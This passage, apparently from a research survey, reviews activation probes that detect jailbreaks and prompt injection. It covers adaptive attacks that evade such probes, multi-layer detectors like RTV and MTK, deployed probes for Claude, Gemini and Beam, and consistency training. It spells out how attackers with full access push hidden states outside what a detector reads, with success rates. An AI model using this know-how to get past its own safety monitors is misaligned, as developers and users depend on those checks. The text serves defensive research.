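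The layer where a probe works best is another clue to what it detects. If it works best just after the first layer, it is probably detecting individual words, because the model has done little processing by then to combine the opening with the request. A probe in a later layer could be detecting more than individual words, but it still needs the other tests.

Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the faulty experiments. It concerns defences that act only when the hidden state at one layer leaves the region typical of harmless prompts. Such a defence will miss any attack that keeps the state inside that region. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish how often real forced openings keep the state there. A monitor that reads the request tokens doesn't have this weakness against forced openings.

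### Would catching new attacks prove a common signature?

SALO has the best results of these on unseen attacks, but they are mostly evidence that the attacks share a signal of harm. That signal is also present when a model refuses a plain harmful request, so it can't identify jailbroken compliance by itself. A monitor that combined it with evidence that the model has started to answer would catch many jailbreaks, even if the attacks shared only a harmful request and a harmful answer.

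The results for FrameShield and for Kadali and Papalexakis's classifiers could come from shared wording. Qian and colleagues' results are, if anything, evidence against a single signature that dominates the hidden state, because many new sources looked different from all the known ones. The sources could still share a smaller component.

A convincing test would train a probe on several attack families to separate successful attacks from failed ones, then apply it to a family it had never seen. The researchers would report AUC within the new family, because AUC measures how well the probe ranks successful attacks above failed ones regardless of the cut-off. They would also include harmless requests in the same attack wording and compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. Kirch and colleagues' test is still the closest to this. Their probes transferred poorly, which is evidence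 against a simple signature that works with the same cut-off for every attack.

Even a probe that passed this test might be detecting only the absence of a refusal signal, which different attacks can cause in different ways. The probe would still be useful for warning that the model is about to comply, but researchers would need interventions to find out whether the attacks share a cause.

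## Can an attacker remove the internal signature?

Most detection results so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade a monitor. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The attacker only needs to keep traces of the jailbreak out of whatever the detector measures, even if they remain elsewhere in the model.

### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to remove the internal signature depends on the attacker's access. Someone who sees only answers, as most chatbot users do, can tell when a request fails but may not know which defence stopped it. Someone who also sees a detector's verdicts can try many prompts and keep those that pass. An attacker with the weights of both the model and the detector can calculate how a change to the prompt would affect the detector's score.

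Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can switch the detector off, so they have no need to evade it. Tests that give attackers full access are therefore mainly a worst case for hosted models, such as one that a company builds from public weights and monitors with a published detector. A detector that fails such a test may still stop attackers who see only the model's answers.

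### What a model has to represent

To write detailed instructions, a model must represent their content at some point, which limits how much an attacker can erase. However, a detector reads only part of the model's hidden states, and the model may not need to represent the content as harmful in order to write it.

Suppose two numbers in the hidden state carry the harmful content, and the model can write the answer whenever they add up to at least 10. A detector raises an alarm when the first number is above 5, so it catches a plain harmful request at (8, 8). A jailbroken version of the request at (3, 8) escapes detection, but the model can still write the answer because the sum is 11. If the detector instead raised an alarm whenever the sum reached 10, no state could both produce the answer and escape. The attacker's chances depend on how many states lead to the same answer and how many of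 them the detector covers.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks could evade harmfulness probes and still elicit harmful answers, although evasion made a model worse at a difficult coding task.

An attacker who controls only the text can't choose hidden states freely. For instance, a suffix or a forced opening can't evade a detector that reads only the request tokens.

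### A probe that stopped no adaptive attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. They then ran an automated attack three times on the same 100 requests, using a search that could check the probe's verdicts. The search placed fluent framing sentences before each request, so it could change the hidden states at the request itself.

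The probe blocked none of the 300 attacked prompts. The attacker got a harmful answer in 73% of attempts with the probe in place, almost the same as the 74% without it. This comparison somewhat favours the attacker, because the searches against the probe started from prompts that the earlier search without it had already found.

The probe may have been easy to evade because it partly responded to something other than harm. It separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.79. A cut-off meant to block 1% of general instructions also blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark used for the attacks. If a probe relies partly on topic or style, new framing can lower its score without making the request less harmful.

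The same kind of probe blocked more attacked prompts in Llama-2-7B, 48 of 100, but nearly all of those attacks would probably have failed anyway. These were the requests for which the search found no prompt that got past the probe. Without the probe, the attack had succeeded on only one of them.

A separate guard model that reads text did much better, cutting attack success on Vicuna-7B from 74% to 3%. But success against the guard rose to 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to an attack in which a language model rewrites the request, even though this attack tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. The probe hardly helped against the rewriting attack either, which succeeded in 21% of attempts with the probe and 22% without any defence.

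### Reading more of the model

One response is to monitor more layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the middle-layer probe with one from an early layer, but 75% of attacks still succeeded. The early probe detected harm poorly, so it added little for the attacker to overcome.

Adding a detector that reads something different may help more. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. An attack designed with full access to a one-layer probe in Qwen3-4B reduced the share of injections the probe caught from 100% to 48%. Under the same attack, the share caught by a separate text classifier fell only from 62.5% to 60%. But the attack was designed against only the probe, and an attacker who knew about both detectors could target both.

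#### The rebuilt JBShield detector

Derya and Sunar (2026) showed in *Revisiting JBShield* that an attacker with full access could often defeat JBShield, which checks for two signals, each in a single layer. They replaced it with a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which they tested on Llama-3-8B.

RTV reads the last five tokens of the prompt in three layers. At each of these 15 places, it measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and that layer's refusal direction. It compares the resulting list of numbers, f, with lists from 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones. For each group, it calculates

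d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where μ is the group's average and Σ describes how its 15 readings vary together. RTV raises an alarm if the smaller of the two distances is too large. It therefore looks for prompts that resemble neither group, and leaves plain harmful requests for the model to refuse.

The distance accounts for whether readings are consistent with one another. Suppose two readings each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt that is 1 above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt that is 1 above average on the first and 1 below on the second has a distance of about 4.5, although neither reading is unusual alone. An attacker who changes one layer therefore has to make matching changes in the others.

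With a cut-off meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV flagged all 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield. Derya and Sunar then tested attacks designed with full knowledge of RTV. The best one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Its search averaged 515 steps per prompt, with a limit of 600, so it might have succeeded more often with a higher limit or a better search method.

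An attacker might do better by changing the type of attack. RTV detected only 58% of PAIR's rewritten prompts, even though they weren't designed to evade it. Derya and Sunar tested only one model, so it isn't clear how well the result generalises.

### Does a signal that causes refusal resist removal?

A detector that treats the refusal signal as its evidence of harm loses that evidence when an attack suppresses refusal. A signal that affects the model's behaviour may seem harder to remove than one that merely accompanies it, because removing it changes the behaviour, but in this case the attacker wants that change.

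*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests HiddenDetect, a detector of this kind that flags a prompt when the hidden states at its end point along a refusal direction. Attacks designed with full access got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B 81% of the time and from Vicuna-7B 90% of the time, and HiddenDetect caught almost none of them.

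A detector could instead look for a mismatch, such as a strong harm signal without the refusal that normally follows. Derya and Sunar argue that RTV benefits from a related conflict, because the attacker has to suppress refusal and make the prompt look harmless. But harmless prompts don't normally trigger refusal, so these aims should rarely conflict. In Derya and Sunar's adaptive tests, every prompt that evaded RTV also stopped the model from refusing.

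Their measurements suggest instead that RTV is hard to evade because it reads several layers, and that the refusal direction's causal role may matter less. In the attacks on JBShield, the hidden states at layer 18 lay between those of harmful and harmless prompts, but by layer 32 they had moved back towards the harmful ones. The attack could change one layer without fully controlling how later layers used the information that remained.

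Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), also follows a prompt through the layers. It tracks which harmless reference prompts are closest at each layer and flags prompts whose sequence of neighbors is unusual. On Vicuna-7B, MTK caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it. In Qian and colleagues' tests, however, it missed most of the attacks that would have succeeded, so the 85% figure may not carry over to other attacks.

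The best signal to monitor would be one the model needs to write the harmful answer. The refusal signal isn't one, since ablating it doesn't stop the model from answering. A harm signal is a better candidate, though the model may not need that either.

### Deployed probes

Developers of large commercial models have also begun to use probes. Their tests cover larger models and more realistic attackers, who usually can't see the weights.

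#### Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final decision combines their scores, with slightly more weight on the probe.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one attack that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but no attack did this for all eight.

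This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break by submitting prompts, but it doesn't show how much the probe contributes. Testers of the previous version, which had two text classifiers and no probe, found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one isn't clear evidence of an improvement. The clearer gain was in the computation required, which fell to about an eighth.

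The results also depend on who does the testing. Bug-bounty participants found no attack on the previous version that got answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

On a fixed set of recorded attacks, probes that read all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers worked better than those that read fewer. The errors of a probe and a text classifier also overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. This supports combining a probe with a text classifier, although the attackers had not adapted the recorded attacks to that combination.

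#### Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed probes informed by this work. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as narratives, and an automated grader checked that the answers were still harmful.

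| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative rewrites missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe chosen for further tests | 2.4% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Same kind of probe, token scores combined differently | 3.6% | 23.0% | 11.5% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.7% | 20.7% | 19.7% |

The chosen probe missed rewrites far more often than it missed known jailbreaks. Combining the token scores differently nearly halved the misses, so the hidden states still contained at least some of the evidence that the chosen probe missed. The linear probe missed the fewest rewrites, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations.

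The rewriting model had only one try at each request. An earlier version that received feedback and tried again did not do significantly better, which suggests that an attacker may not need detailed access to evade a probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

#### Beam

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe for Reflection AI's Beam-501B-A23B updates a small memory at every token, so its score reflects the earlier conversation as well as the current token. They tested it on recorded attacks by an automated agent that had adapted to Beam's existing safeguards.

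Before monitoring, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. Only 0.56% both succeeded and got past the probe, which caught most of the other successful attempts before the answer began. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, 77 had at least one successful attack before monitoring, and 16 still had one that the probe missed.

The attacking agent received no feedback from the probe, so these figures don't show how well the probe would resist an attacker who adapted to it. Such an attacker could start from the attacks the probe already misses.

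### What does evasion cost?

Evading the Vicuna-7B probe took almost no effort, while the search for ways to evade RTV took much longer and mostly failed. The difference may come from the detectors, but the studies also used different models and search methods.

Evasion can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer so that text classifiers don't recognise them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks. An attacker may therefore get past the defence but receive a wrong answer.

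An attacker who can fine-tune the model may not have to give up much ability. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 could evade text classifiers with little loss of ability. Probes still detected the harmful content with an AUC of at least 0.97 after three attempts to train the signal away, though none of these attempts optimised directly against the probe.

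The two results fit the limit in principle. Disguising text can hide its meaning from a separate classifier, but the model has to work out the meaning to give a useful answer, so a probe may be able to read it from the model's activations. An attack aimed directly at the probe is a harder test, and probes on smaller open-weight models often failed it.

### Training the model instead of monitoring it

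Developers can also train a model so that attacks change its internal states less. If a request the model normally refuses produced the same states with the attack added, the model would still refuse it, and the attacker would gain nothing by evading a detector.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested this approach against an attacker that learned by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

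| Model | Before training | Consistent activations | Consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |

In three of the four models, training the activations to be consistent stopped more attacks than training only the outputs. But a third of the attacks on Gemma-4-E4B still succeeded.
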